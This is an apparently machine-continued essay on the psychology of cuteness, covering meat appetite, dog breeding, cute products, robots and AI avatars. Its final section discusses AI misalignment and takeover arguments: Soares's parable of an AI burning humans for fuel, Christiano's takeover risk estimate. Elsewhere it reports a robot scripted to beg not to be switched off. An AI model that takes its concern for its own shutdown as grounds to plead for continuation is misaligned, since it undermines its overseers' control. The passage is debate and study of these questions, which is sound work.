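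People seem to favour cute dogs in real life too. *Why people eat animals* cites research in which people preferred dogs with baby-like features as pets, and other research in which owners treated cute dogs more humanely. But the cause and effect in the second finding could easily be reversed, since people who dote on their dogs probably find them cuter than a stranger would.

In 2017 Agathe Colléony and colleagues studied donations to a Paris zoo's animal sponsorship scheme. Donors favoured charismatic species, and how close a species was to extinction made no clear difference. A tiger is charismatic but doesn't look much like a baby, so this shows the pull of appearance in general rather than of infant-like features. But Diogo Veríssimo and colleagues, who analysed visits to two conservation charities' websites the same year, estimated that better promotion could raise donors' interest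 in an unappealing species by up to 26 times. A charity that puts a panda on its leaflets may also spend the money it raises on frogs, so the animal that attracts a donation may not be the one that benefits.

### Meat

People who find lambs cute may still eat them. Campaigners against meat have long used pictures of chicks and piglets, hoping that tenderness toward the animals will reduce people's appetite for meat. Piazza, McLatchie and Olesen (2018) tested this in *Baby animals and appetite for meat*.

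In the first experiment, 168 American meat-eaters saw a photograph of the same cooked dish below a picture of the animal it supposedly came from: a calf, a bull, a baby kangaroo or an adult kangaroo. They rated how appetising the dish looked from 0 to 100. The average was 53 with baby animals and 58 with adults, a difference too small to be conclusive. The type of meat mattered far more, with beef averaging 73 and kangaroo 40. The young animals scored 85 for cuteness and the adults 49, so a large increase in cuteness produced at most a small loss of appetite.

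The effect seemed to occur only in women, although the evidence for women alone was also weak. Two more experiments strengthened the evidence. Together, the three experiments had 781 participants, according to The Conversation's *Baby animals really do reduce your appetite for meat*, and gave considerable evidence that baby animals temporarily reduce women's appetite for meat, but weaker evidence for men. The third experiment added a dish with no animal beside it. People found the meat most appetising when they saw no animal and least appetising when they saw a baby animal. Some of the loss of appetite therefore came from being reminded that meat comes from an animal, whatever the animal looks like.

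Zickfeld, Kunst and Hohle (2018), in *Too sweet to eat*, ran four experiments with 1,074 people in the United States and Norway and published their predictions beforehand. Cuter animals made Americans somewhat less willing to eat meat, but the effect was weaker in Norway. In every experiment, people felt more empathy for cuter animals, and those who felt more empathy were less willing to eat them. This indirect link can appear even when cuteness has little overall effect, so it is better evidence that cute animals arouse empathy than that empathy changes what people eat.

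All of these answers are about imaginary meals, and nobody tracked what the participants ate afterward. If their loss of appetite lasted only while a picture was on the screen, it may have saved no animals. An earlier survey that Piazza and colleagues describe also complicates the role of cuteness, because people felt more disgust at eating both cute and ugly animals.

### What cuteness is for

Psychologists have proposed at least four answers to the question of what the response to cuteness does for the people who feel it.

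Lorenz argued that infant-like features prompt adults to give care. Babies die without care, so adults who feel tender towards them leave more descendants, and puppies benefit because they happen to share those features. This predicts that people will be gentler after seeing something cute, and the tweezer experiments support it. It should also predict that the infants who need the most help get the strongest response, but newborns are more helpless than older babies and often less cute, and sickly-looking infants are less cute than healthy ones. A defender of Lorenz could reply that evolution would not favour caring equally for every infant, because parents with little food left more descendants by feeding those likely to survive. That may well be right, but it would mean that tenderness evolved to help adults leave descendants and is an unreliable guide to which infant most needs help.

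In 2011 Sherman and Haidt, two of the psychologists behind the tweezer game, argued instead that cuteness makes people want to engage with something socially, to play with it, talk to it and wonder what it is thinking. Care may follow indirectly, because people come to see the creature as someone who matters. If so, babies should be cutest when they can respond to others, rather than at birth when they need the most help, and cute animals should get more moral concern. Piazza and colleagues found some support for the second prediction before their meat experiments. People showed more moral concern for farm animals that seemed young, cute and vulnerable and that aroused tenderness, independently of how intelligent or harmful they thought the animals were.

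Nittono's digit search was meant as evidence against this account, because people don't play with a page of numbers. That objection depends on the result, which later failures to find an effect on attention have weakened.

Nittono sees the feeling mainly as a desire to approach. In his view, people want to be near anything pleasant and unthreatening, and a baby is only the clearest example. This explains why people call things cute that have few infant features, as the puppies in the adoption study suggest. It also doesn't require an urge to look after anything. Narrower attention would fit too, because people often focus narrowly on something they want to get closer to. In Fox and Ziv's larger study, however, people said they wanted to get closer to the puppies more than to the adult dogs, but they performed no better afterwards. Wanting to approach may be part of the response, but its effect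 on attention remains in doubt.

The fourth account starts with the feeling of being moved, which Steinnes, Blomster and colleagues (2019) call *kama muta* (Sanskrit for "moved by love") in *Too Cute for Words*. They think it arises when a relationship suddenly becomes closer. People feel it at weddings and reunions, and often report warmth in the chest or tears. With a cute animal, the new closeness is between the viewer and the animal. It can also be between two animals, so watching them cuddle should move people more than seeing only their faces.

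The researchers tested both claims with videos. In the first study, 217 people watched a cute animal, such as a kitten or rabbit, and an animal that few people find cute, such as an anglerfish. They rated how moved they felt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.1 for the cute animal and 0.5 for the other. The difference is large, but 2.1 is well below the middle of the scale. Kittens also differ from anglerfish in almost every respect, so cuteness may not explain the whole difference.

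The second study made a fairer comparison by pairing videos of the same animals in the same setting, one showing them cuddling or feeding and the other showing them hardly interacting. The 139 participants found the cuddling animals more moving (2.3 against 1.6), somewhat more human, and cuter (4.9 against 4.1), although the animals' heads were the same shape in both videos. This suggests that part of what people call cuteness depends on what an animal is doing, which measurements of its forehead can't capture. Steinnes and colleagues recorded only what people said they felt, so they did not test whether being moved makes anyone more helpful.

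The four accounts overlap, and each has some evidence for part of the response. People want to get closer to cute animals, feel warmly towards them and tend to take their interests more seriously. The evidence is weakest for the claim that these responses reliably lead people to help. Recognising the features isn't enough, since *Individuals with Psychopathic Traits and Poor Attitudes towards Animals* reports that people with such traits can recognise them but give them less attention. A better test would set cuteness against need by letting participants give real money to a cute healthy animal or a plain sick one. Donations to the healthy animal would fit the accounts based on approach and closeness, but would be hard to explain with Lorenz's account in its simplest form.

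*Cute aggression* is the urge some people feel to squeeze, pinch or bite a very cute animal, often while clenching their hands or teeth. In 2015, Oriana Aragón and colleagues found that the pictures that produced this urge also made people want to look after the animal. They compared the reaction to crying at good news, and suggested that expressing an opposite emotion helps people calm down when a positive feeling becomes too strong. In 2018, Katherine Stavropoulos and Laura Alba recorded the brain activity of people looking at cute animals and babies, and found that the urge was associated with feeling overwhelmed. People with the urge don't want to hurt the animal, and there is little sign that they do. But the reaction shows that a strong feeling about something cute can take a form that doesn't help it.

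### Puppy eyes

People decide which dogs find homes and which have puppies, so their ordinary preferences can affect dogs. Bridget Waller and colleagues looked for this effect in British animal shelters in 2013. They filmed 27 dogs for two minutes each as a person approached the kennel, counted the dogs' facial movements and recorded how long each dog took to be adopted. Dogs that raised their inner eyebrows more often were adopted sooner. The researchers estimated that a dog that did this five times would wait about 50 days, and one that did it fifteen times about 28.

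This is one of the few findings about a real benefit to an animal. Raising the inner brow makes a dog's eyes look larger, and so more like an infant's. But the movement also resembles the human expression of sadness, so visitors may have wanted to comfort an unhappy dog rather than take home a cute one. The study had 27 dogs and no control over which ones raised their brows, so the movement could have been a sign of something else people liked, such as the dog's interest in the visitor.

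Dogs seemed to have evolved a special ability to raise the inner brow. In 2019 Juliane Kaminski, Waller and colleagues dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. All the dogs had a well-defined muscle for this movement, while the wolves had only a few scattered fibres and some connective tissue in its place. The wolves they filmed also raised their brows less often and less strongly than dogs did. They concluded that people had preferred dogs with expressive eyebrows during the tens of thousands of years since domestication, perhaps without noticing.

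In 2024 two groups reported well-developed brow muscles in African wild dogs and in coyotes, which nobody has bred for their looks. This weakens the case that human tenderness reshaped the dog's face. The common ancestor of wolves and coyotes may have had the muscle, in which case wolves lost it and dogs kept it. People could still have favoured dogs that used it, but they need not have created it. The four wolves examined are also too few to show how much the muscle varies among wolves.

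Timing may help puppies too. In 2018 Nadine Chersini, Nathan Hall and Clive Wynne asked 51 people to rate photographs of puppies from three breeds at different ages. People found the puppies most attractive at six to eight weeks, around the time their mothers stop feeding them. Human interest would be most useful to a street dog at that age. But familiarity might also explain the preference, because breeders commonly sell puppies at about eight weeks. The peak also fits badly with the idea that appeal follows need in general, because newborn puppies are far more helpless.

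### Flat faces

The Pekingese was on the lovable side of Lorenz's 1943 drawing. Like the pug, the bulldog and the French bulldog, it is a *brachycephalic* breed, meaning it has a short, flat face. Breeders have greatly shortened the skulls of these dogs but not the soft tissue inside, so the palate and tongue can block the airway, and the nostrils are often too narrow. Many of these dogs snore, overheat and struggle to breathe after a short run. Their eyes bulge because the sockets are shallow. Bulging eyes look larger, but they are easier to scratch and harder for the lids to cover.

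Breeding dogs for flat, infant-like faces harms their health. In a 2022 comparison of veterinary records by Dan O'Neill and colleagues at the Royal Veterinary College, pugs had about 54 times the odds of being diagnosed with obstructed breathing that other British dogs had, and about 13 times the odds of being diagnosed with corneal ulcers. A 2024 study of more than half a million British dogs by Kirsten McMillan and colleagues found a median lifespan of 9.8 years for French bulldogs, compared with 12.5 for dogs overall.

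None of this has kept buyers away. The French bulldog became the most registered breed in the United States in 2022, ending the Labrador's 31 years at the top of the American Kennel Club's list, and it stayed first in 2023 and 2024.

The evidence that baby schema explains the popularity of flat-faced dogs is weaker than the evidence that these dogs are prone to disease. *Are Brachycephalic Dogs Really Cute?* treats their appeal as an open question and examines online descriptions of them. People may also choose these dogs because they are small enough for an apartment, need little exercise and appear in many celebrities' photographs. Fashion strongly influences the popularity of breeds of every shape. Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues compared the popularity of American breeds over eight decades and found that healthier, longer-lived or better-behaved breeds were generally no more popular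 than others. The more popular breeds tended to have more inherited disorders. Still, buyers of flat-faced dogs say in surveys that appearance was a leading reason for their choice, and large eyes and a short muzzle are a large part of that appearance.

Perhaps the owners don't know their dogs are ill. In 2012 Rowena Packer and colleagues questioned people who had brought their dogs to a veterinary hospital. Of the owners whose dogs had the breathing disorder, 58 percent said their dog had no breathing problem, although they also reported frequent signs of one. Many seemed to regard snoring and gasping as normal for the breed. The sample included only 31 affected dogs, but a much larger survey in 2019 found something similar. Of 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs, 71 percent described their dog as in very good health or the best health possible, though about a fifth of the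 dogs had already had surgery for a problem linked to their body shape.

Ignorance explains only part of it, since owners who have paid for an operation know their dog had a health problem. In further results from the same survey, 93 percent said they would want the same breed again. They praised the dogs' affection and suitability as companions, so their loyalty did not depend only on what first attracted them.

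Many of these owners are devoted to their dogs and spend a lot on their treatment, which is the care Lorenz expected an infant-like face to draw. But that care begins after the purchase, and the purchase pays a breeder to produce more dogs with the same face. Someone who buys the flattest-faced puppy in a litter can look after it tenderly all its life and still have helped ensure that the next litter will have trouble breathing.

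## Cute products, robots and avatars, 2011 to 2026

Designers give infant-like features to things they want people to buy, use or trust, including robots and the avatars that represent AI systems. Tenderness can benefit a pug, which may struggle to breathe because of its flat face, but a car or a stapler has no needs to meet. Researchers have measured how cute people find these objects, what people choose after seeing them, and how leniently people judge a machine that makes mistakes. These measures don't show whether people would look after the object, though a few robot experiments come closer to testing that.

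### Car fronts

People readily see a face in the front of a car, with the headlights as eyes, the grille as a nose and the air intake as a mouth. In *Isn't It Cute*, Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011) used this resemblance to test baby schema on something that isn't alive. They removed the logos from greyscale photographs of 16 cars. A graphic designer then enlarged the headlights by 20 percent, shrank the middle grille by 20 percent, and made the air intake 20 percent narrower but 20 percent taller, because babies have small mouths with relatively thick lips. The designer altered photographs of 16 young adults in a similar way, but by only 10 percent, because larger changes made the faces look unnatural.

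Miesler and Leder had already found, in two rating experiments in *The cute look*, that people could detect the baby schema in car fronts. The new study added *facial electromyography*, which uses electrodes on the skin to pick up muscle activity too slight to see. One pair sat over the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth in a smile, and another over the muscle that furrows the brow. Exclusions left 28 students who looked at the cars and 21 who looked at the faces.

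On a seven-point scale, the students rated the altered cars 3.75 for cuteness on average and the originals 3.49. The difference was about half a standard deviation, much the same as for the human faces. The students' smiling muscles were also more active when they looked at the altered cars, starting within the first second, while their frowning muscles showed no difference. Hildebrandt's students, however, had not reliably smiled more at cuter babies.

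Miesler and colleagues took the quick smile as a sign of an innate response, but the order of the experiment makes this doubtful. The students first rated every car twice for attractiveness, and neither their ratings nor the activity of their smiling muscles differed reliably between the altered cars and the originals. The difference in muscle activity appeared only when they began to judge cuteness, on their third viewing of each picture, and it was gone by the fourth. An automatic response to big headlights should appear at first sight, whatever question people are answering. Miesler and colleagues acknowledge that calling the response automatic is speculative, because asking about cuteness had already put the idea in the students' minds.

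They also concluded that the response does not wear off with repetition, because the students' smiling muscles responded about as much to the altered cars the second time they judged cuteness. But the response to the ordinary cars rose to the same level, so the altered cars no longer drew a stronger one.

The experiment did not measure whether anyone wanted to buy the cars. Jan Landwehr, Ann McGill and Herrmann examined sales in a separate paper that year, but they studied friendly and aggressive "expressions" rather than baby schema. People most liked fronts that combined an upturned, smile-like grille with slanted, aggressive headlights. Miesler and colleagues doubted that infant-like features would help sell trucks or muscle cars, which are supposed to look strong.

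### Fun instead of protection

Some cute products, such as a bottle opener shaped like a ballerina, don't resemble babies. Nenkov and Scott (2014), in *So Cute I Could Eat It Up*, called their appeal *whimsical cuteness*. Schnurr (2019) defines it as cuteness that people associate with fun and playfulness, not vulnerability.

Nenkov and Scott predicted that whimsical products would make people treat themselves. To test this, they invited 33 undergraduates to what they called an ice-cream taste test. According to NYU ITP, a programme at New York University, each student scooped as much vanilla as they liked into a bowl, which the experimenters then weighed. Some students used an ordinary red scoop, and others used one shaped like a smiling woman in a red dress. The two scoops held the same amount, but according to Dawn's *Different kinds of cuteness*, students with the cute one served themselves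 about 30 percent more. The figure was an adult, so the extra ice cream is hard to attribute to baby schema.

In another of their experiments, people used a gift card to choose from 22 films. Pacific Standard's *The Design of Gift Cards May Influence Purchasing Behavior* reports that 13 were box-office hits, such as *The Avengers*, and nine were more demanding, such as *The Artist*. People whose card had colourful dots chose a higher share of hits than people with either of two other cards. In a third experiment, 85 students saw either a plain or a whimsical stapler. Alpha Architect's *So Cute I Could Eat it Up* (2014), an article by a psychologist on an investment firm's blog, reports that those who saw the whimsical one were more likely to say they would use it for something fun, like an art project.

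Nenkov and Scott's explanation is *priming*, in which seeing one thing brings related ideas to mind and so affects what a person does next. A playful object makes people think of fun, which makes them readier to reward themselves. Baby schema instead makes them think of vulnerability and caretaking, so it doesn't lead to indulgence. Nenkov and Scott based the claim about baby schema partly on the tweezer game, which measured how careful people were, not how much they wanted to take care of someone.

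The ice-cream experiment's strength is that it measured what people did, but it included only 33 students, and other researchers have failed to reproduce many priming effects from those years. The stapler result can be explained without priming, since a stapler that looks like a toy seems better suited to play than to office work. In a follow-up, Scott and Nenkov explored whether reminding consumers of their responsibilities could curb the indulgence.

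The distinction is useful even if the effect on ice cream turns out to be smaller than 30 percent. Someone who calls an object cute may feel protective towards it or may only be amused by it, and a cuteness rating doesn't show which. The object's features don't show it either. Alpha Architect's example of whimsical cuteness is the baby in Super Bowl advertisements for the online broker E-Trade. He is a real baby, with a baby's forehead and cheeks, but viewers are meant to laugh at an infant who trades shares rather than worry about him.

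*Cuteness conquest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on which kind of cuteness suits which brand, using simulated posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Baby-schema cuteness worked better for brands that people saw as warm, and whimsical cuteness for brands they saw as competent. A good match strengthened people's sense of a personal relationship with the brand, which in turn improved their opinion of it. The effect was stronger among people who felt socially excluded. This suggests that baby schema in advertising may appeal to people who want company. These consumers may have been looking for comfort rather than wanting to give it, which is close to the reverse of Lorenz's idea.

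### Plush toys, cushions and touch

The situation an object is in can also affect how cute it looks. Steinnes and colleagues had found that animals seemed cuter when cuddling. In *Beyond the baby schema*, Ohashi and Nittono (2026) tested whether an object looks cuter when somebody is touching it. They surveyed adults online, using the word *kawaii* for 198 people in Japan and "cute" for 199 in the United States.

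Each participant saw four photographs of a person sitting at a table with an object. A plush panda and a plush triceratops represented high baby schema, and two cylindrical cushions, one black and one grey, represented low baby schema. The person either held the object in both hands or rested their hands on the table, and the photograph did not show their face. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how cute the object was, how cute the person was, and how cute they thought the person found the object. Ohashi and Nittono had published their predictions beforehand.

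| Effect on how cute the object seemed (in standard deviations) | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plush toy instead of cushion | 2.82 | 2.38 |
| Touched instead of not touched | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The first effect is very large by the standards of psychology, and the second is about a twentieth of its size. The effect of touch was statistically significant in the United States (*p* = .021) but not in Japan (*p* = .121). It was also significant in an unplanned analysis that combined the two samples (*p* = .007). In a press summary, *Discovered a new feature* (2026), the University of Osaka described the results as consistent in both countries, without mentioning that the effect on the object's rating was inconclusive in Japan alone. The university also advised advertisers to photograph products in someone's hands, which on these figures would make very little difference to how cute the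 product looks.

Touch had a clearer effect on the other two ratings. In both countries, participants rated the person as cuter when that person was holding the object, and assumed that the person found the object cuter. The second result is not surprising, since people tend to pick up things they like.

A panda, unlike a grey cylinder, has a face, fur-like colouring and limbs, and resembles a living animal, so the comparison can't show how much of the very large effect of 2.82 comes from infant-like proportions. In Miesler's experiment, where only the cars' proportions changed, the effect was about a fifth as large. Ohashi and Nittono suggest that dolls resembling babies and dolls resembling adults might give different results.

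They had also predicted that touch would matter more for the plush toys than for the cushions, but found no sign of this. The effects of baby schema and touch may add together, as Lorenz thought the effects of the separate infantile features did. But the effect of touch was so small that any difference between toys and cushions would be very hard to detect. Touched objects also seemed somewhat more infantile and more beautiful, perhaps because participants rated these qualities on the same page as cuteness. Touch may therefore improve people's general impression of an object rather than their sense of its cuteness.

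The University of Osaka concluded more broadly that cuteness is linked to a wish to approach harmless things, not to an instinct to care for infants. This is Nittono's own account. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because nobody in it had the chance to approach or look after anything.

### Going easy on a robot

Research on robots has also focused on what makes them look cute. Wang's *Kawaii Computing* (2024) reviewed 69 papers from 2000 to 2023 that dealt with *kawaii* robots, virtual characters and interfaces, though fewer than half made *kawaii* a main topic. Small size and round shapes, which fit Lorenz's list, came up repeatedly, but so did features outside it, namely bright colours, girlishness and a resemblance to Japanese comics.

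A robot's cuteness may affect how people judge its work. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, studied this because some robots learn from praise and criticism. In one such system, TAMER, a person watches a robot and marks its actions as good or bad. The software learns to predict which actions the person will approve of and chooses those.

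Such a system depends on honest criticism, but people are reluctant to criticise. In an earlier experiment by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, 17 percent of participants who were training a program to play *Tetris* kept praising it even though it played terribly. If people praise useless moves, a robot can keep repeating them and never finish the task. Eggers and colleagues suspected that a cute face would make this worse.

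Researchers mounted a tablet on a one-armed robot to give it a face. The cute version had large eyes in the middle of the screen, which left room for a high forehead. The other version had smaller eyes, set higher up. Fourteen people watched four recordings of each version trying to pick up a plush toy and put it in the right place. The robot succeeded in two and failed in two, and participants pressed one key to praise it and another to criticize it. They rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the other 2.8.

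With the cute face, participants gave an average of 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the other face. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .061), even on a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach by counting only a difference in the predicted direction. The ratio also varied widely between participants. Some encouraged both robots, and one said that the robot "is trying his best". Eggers and colleagues describe the study as a pilot, and it is best treated as a reason to run a larger one.

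The researchers also altered TAMER to compensate for users who were too kind. Their version checks the person's feedback against the task's score and, if the person praises too many bad moves, randomly changes some of the praise to criticism. It did better than the original in a simple computer game. But the correction only works when the task has a score, and TAMER was meant to let people teach a robot when no such score exists.

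If the effect is real, people who go easy on a cute robot may feel kindly towards it, but their leniency would make it worse at its job. Honest criticism would improve its performance more, as it does a student's.

Companies want customers to be lenient when machines fail. In 2021 Xingyang Lv and colleagues reported three experiments on AI assistants that made mistakes while serving customers. People were more tolerant when the assistant was cute, partly because they felt tenderness towards it, though this depended on how serious the failure was and how pressed for time they were. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, cite other studies in which cute avatars increased trust and forgiveness after a failure. They also cite evidence that babyfaced doctors have more satisfied patients but are more likely to be thought deceptive in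 malpractice cases.

This kind of forgiveness requires little of the customer, and it benefits the company. Someone who doesn't mind waiting while a cute assistant corrects a booking is being patient, but isn't giving anything up for the assistant's sake.

### What people expect a cute avatar to do

Zhang and Liu's own experiments tested what people expect a decision-maker to do. They used the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. First, 858 Chinese university students said what they would do themselves. Then they read that a worker in a control room could switch the track, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the worker was to do it.

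In the first experiment, the students knew only the worker's name, either Liu Guo or Liu Guoguo. In Chinese, a name with a repeated syllable sounds childlike. In the second, they saw a photograph of either a babyfaced or a mature-looking person, and in the third, they saw either a cuter or a less cute AI avatar.

| Average estimate that the decision-maker would sacrifice one to save five | Childlike or cute | Comparison |
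|---|---|---|
| Name (205 students) | 63.7 | 71.0 |
| Human face (307 students) | 56.2 | 67.8 |
| AI avatar (346 students) | 63.2 | 72.4 |

In each experiment, students thought the childlike or cute decision-maker was less likely to make the sacrifice, but still more likely to make it than not. The differences ranged from 7 to 12 points and remained when the researchers controlled for what the students would have done themselves.

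Using the faces and the avatars, Zhang and Liu found that perceived warmth didn't explain the result. Students rated the babyfaced person and the cute avatar as warmer, but the warmer they thought a decision-maker was, the more likely they thought it was to switch the track, rather than being reluctant to kill. This may be because saving five people also seems kind. Perceived competence didn't explain the result either, since it did not reliably differ between the cute and comparison versions.

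Another possibility is that people expect anyone childlike to do nothing, since refusing to kill looks the same from outside as freezing. The third experiment gave marginal evidence for this. Students found the cute avatar less serious and expected less serious avatars to act less often. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would need a dilemma in which somebody has to act to avoid the sacrifice, such as one where the trolley is already heading for the one person and switching the track would send it towards the five. If people then expected the cute decision-maker to switch the track, they would be assuming that it objects to sacrificing someone, rather than that it is passive.

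Each experiment also used only one example of each kind, so the students may have been reacting to something else about that particular name, face or avatar. Lorenz's claim was about physical features, and applying baby schema to a name goes well beyond it. "Guoguo" may make people think of a child, but the result for names may come from what people know about children rather than from a releasing mechanism.

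The avatar result matters most for how people might use such systems, because a designer can quickly change an avatar's eyes without touching the software that makes the decisions. Someone who expects a system with a rounder face to be gentler is judging its behaviour by a feature that doesn't affect it. However, the students did not have to trust the avatar with anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on that expectation.

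### Sparing a robot

At a workshop in Geneva in 2013, Kate Darling and Hannes Gassert gave groups of people robots called Pleos to play with. A Pleo looks like a baby dinosaur, with a big head and large eyes, and whimpers when handled roughly. After about an hour, the organisers asked the participants to destroy the robots, and they refused. One man finally took a hatchet to a single Pleo after the organisers threatened to destroy all of them unless someone did. This was a demonstration with no comparison group, and the participants refused in front of one another.

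In a 2015 experiment, Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to watch a small scuttling toy that looks like an insect and then hit it with a mallet. People hesitated longer if the experimenters had introduced the toy with a name and a life story. The toy has almost none of the features on Lorenz's list, so people can be reluctant to harm an object for reasons other than its looks.

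A robot's words can have the same effect. In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues had people do tasks with Nao, a child-sized humanoid robot, and then told them they could switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of those 43 left it on. Some said they felt sorry for it, and others said it had asked them not to switch it off.

People in these studies held back from harming a robot, which is closer to care than a rating is, but doing so meant only a few seconds' delay or a little awkwardness with the experimenter. None of the three studies varied how infant-like the robot looked. Everyone in Horstmann's experiment saw the same big-headed Nao, but it pleaded with only some of them. To isolate the effect of looks, an experimenter could give one robot two faces, as Eggers and colleagues did, and let people give up part of their payment to protect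 it from damage.

Outside the laboratory, some people spend money on looking after robots. When Sony stopped repairing its original Aibo robot dogs in 2014, owners in Japan paid a company founded by former Sony engineers to repair them with parts from Aibos that no longer worked. A Buddhist temple held funerals for the Aibos used for parts. By 2014 the youngest dogs were about eight years old. The owners had named them and lived with them for years, so they were probably paying to keep a companion, whatever had first drawn them to it.

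## The argument that an AI's concern could follow signs of humanness, 2023 to 2026

People can react to signs of humanness in machines. Some will leave a robot on because it begged them to, and many hesitate to hit a toy that has a name. The argument by analogy is that an AI system could likewise react to signs of humanness in people. Suppose training gives a system *learned concern*, a disposition to give weight to how someone fares. That concern might respond to *humanness cues*, surface signs that a human is present, such as a name, a face, first-person speech or words of distress. The system could then show concern where no human is present, much as people feel tenderness toward a doll.

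Writers on AI risk have disputed parts of this argument since 2023, mostly in blog comments. None of the writers discussed here states the whole argument in terms of baby schema, so the numbered version is a reconstruction.

### The premises

The human half has four steps:

1. Adults who looked after infants left more descendants, and natural selection shaped their responses through features that usually went with infants.
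2. The resulting response reacts to the features, without a separate check that an infant is there.
3. Where the features and the infant come apart, the response can follow the features.
4. When people can shape the object, they make things with more of the features and less of the infant.

The AI half runs parallel to it:

5. Training rewards a system for treating people well, but people enter the training process only through signs, such as typed messages, ratings and complaints.
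6. The concern that results may therefore react to the signs.
7. Where the signs and the people come apart, the concern can follow the signs. It may go to a fictional character who pleads convincingly, or miss a person who shows no distress.
8. A system with enough power over its surroundings could produce the signs in quantity without the people.

The last four steps don't follow from the first four. At most, the first four show that one process rewarded care and produced a response that can misfire this way. That would make it less surprising if another process did the same.

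The general comparison between evolution and training comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten explains that evolution selected people for spreading their genes but gave them hunger, a sex drive, a wish for status and other drives. Those drives now lead some people into monasteries, and others use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to miss its target just as widely, whatever developers train for. Steps 6 and 7 apply this comparison to concern for people, and that application is part of the reconstruction. Soares and another writer, Oliver Habryka, have each described something close to step 8.

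### How far the human evidence goes

The evidence is strongest for the claim that people react to the features themselves, but only when the reaction is finding something cute, as with the altered photographs of babies. The altered car fronts also provide decent evidence that this reaction can misfire on objects that aren't babies.

Both findings are weaker as evidence about care. The Dutch mothers were fairly willing to look after even the least cute babies, and the experiments in which people spared a robot didn't test infant-like looks. This is a problem for the AI argument, which is frightening because it implies that an AI would have no concern for a real person who lacked the right signs of humanness. The closest human evidence is McCabe's finding that abused children had older-looking faces, which is only a correlation.

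The claim about natural selection is only a suggestion, because the evidence doesn't settle whether the response is inborn. That question matters less for the AI argument than it did for Lorenz. An AI would learn its concern, so the analogy is closer if people also learn their tenderness, from infants, dolls and other people's cooing.

The evidence partly supports the claim about shaping the object. Toy makers gave teddy bears higher foreheads, and breeders produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. A 2026 paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes the same tendency in other areas of life, where people who adopt a proxy for something they value tend to maximise the proxy. For example, if a university counts publications, its researchers will publish more but worse papers.

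But dolls haven't replaced children. Parents who buy a doll with fatter cheeks than any infant's still feed their infant, whereas the argument about AI holds only if an AI's concern for the substitute displaces its concern for humans. Oystercatchers did choose giant dummy eggs over their own, but they presumably have no concept of an egg.

### Cows and cow-shaped objects

In a 2023 post, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", Soares argued that humans happen to have inherited their concern for many kinds of minds, including alien ones, and that an AI wouldn't acquire it just by becoming intelligent. The post includes a parable, reprinted in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* on the website for his book with Yudkowsky. In the parable, engineers reassure one another that their AI will have complex values. The AI then burns every human for fuel and fills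 galaxies with puppet shows, in which "vaguely human-shaped mockeries" perform dances that satisfy drives it picked up in training. Nobody is left to watch the shows, and the AI itself feels nothing.

Soares meant the parable to show that complexity alone is worth little. It also illustrates step 8, because something of the human shape outlasts the humans. But he never says that the AI's drives began as concern, and a system that learned to predict text might end up making puppets without having cared about anyone.

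In another post that year, Soares considered the hope that AIs would keep humans around as people keep horses, which they still like but no longer need for transport. He agreed that this would save us if the AI enjoyed having humans around more than it enjoyed whatever puppets it could build from the same matter, but he thought nobody knew how to make an AI care in that way.

The best-known reply to "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop methods for training AI systems on human preferences. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him almost certain that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for raw materials, and he thought they had no good grounds for such confidence. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent.

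Christiano used *kindness* to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He thought humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of theirs this way, while Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to put an AI's share below a trillionth. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he found it odd to expect the next ones to be a million times less kind.

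Christiano also argued that people care, slightly, about actual cows (the target) getting what the cows want, and not only about how cows look (the cue). If people only liked the look of cows, he said, they would do better with "highly optimized cow-shaped objects".

The animal studies support him only in part. People pay for vets and sanctuaries and support laws against cruelty, which would make no sense if they cared only about appearances. But students were more willing to take in the penguin chick than the gull, even though they thought the gull needed help more. People seem to care about the animal itself, but its looks seem to affect how much concern it gets.

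### Kindness as a misfire

Christiano then went through the reasons someone might give for expecting no kindness from AI. The exchange comes closest to Lorenz in one of these reasons, that human kindness is only a misfire of something else, such as kindness toward relatives or attachment to babies.

He replied that training will also select AI systems for certain traits, such as doing what humans like or appearing kind. He thought that someone guessing in advance would have had about as good a case for expecting kindness to come from this as for expecting it to come from attachment to babies in humans. He also thought humans had, if anything, stronger incentives to be unkind than AI systems do, and that the idea of kindness as a misfire was mostly ungrounded evolutionary psychology.

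This is a good answer to the objection that a misfire can't produce kindness. In evolutionary terms a misfire is an accident, but a person who feels sorry for a stray dog isn't pretending. It is less helpful for working out what an AI would care about. If attachment to babies can spread to puppies and then to cars, an AI's attachment to users, even if sincere, could spread to other things and leave the users neglected.

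Christiano addressed this possibility in a second comment. He understood Yudkowsky to expect that training would yield the equivalent of "ice cream and condoms" once a system left its training conditions. Ice cream is a supernormal stimulus for a taste that once led people to ripe fruit and fat, and condoms separate sex from the reproduction it evolved for. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky had used similar, and apparently weaker, influences to explain why humans stayed nice in new conditions. He thought such reasoning could lower the chance of a kind AI to 50 percent or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

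One opposing argument did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they became very clever. If it had kept selecting them as they became clever, it might have removed their kindness. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it grows more capable. Christiano thought this would matter only if kindness put a system at a disadvantage in training.

### Who counts, and what counts as helping

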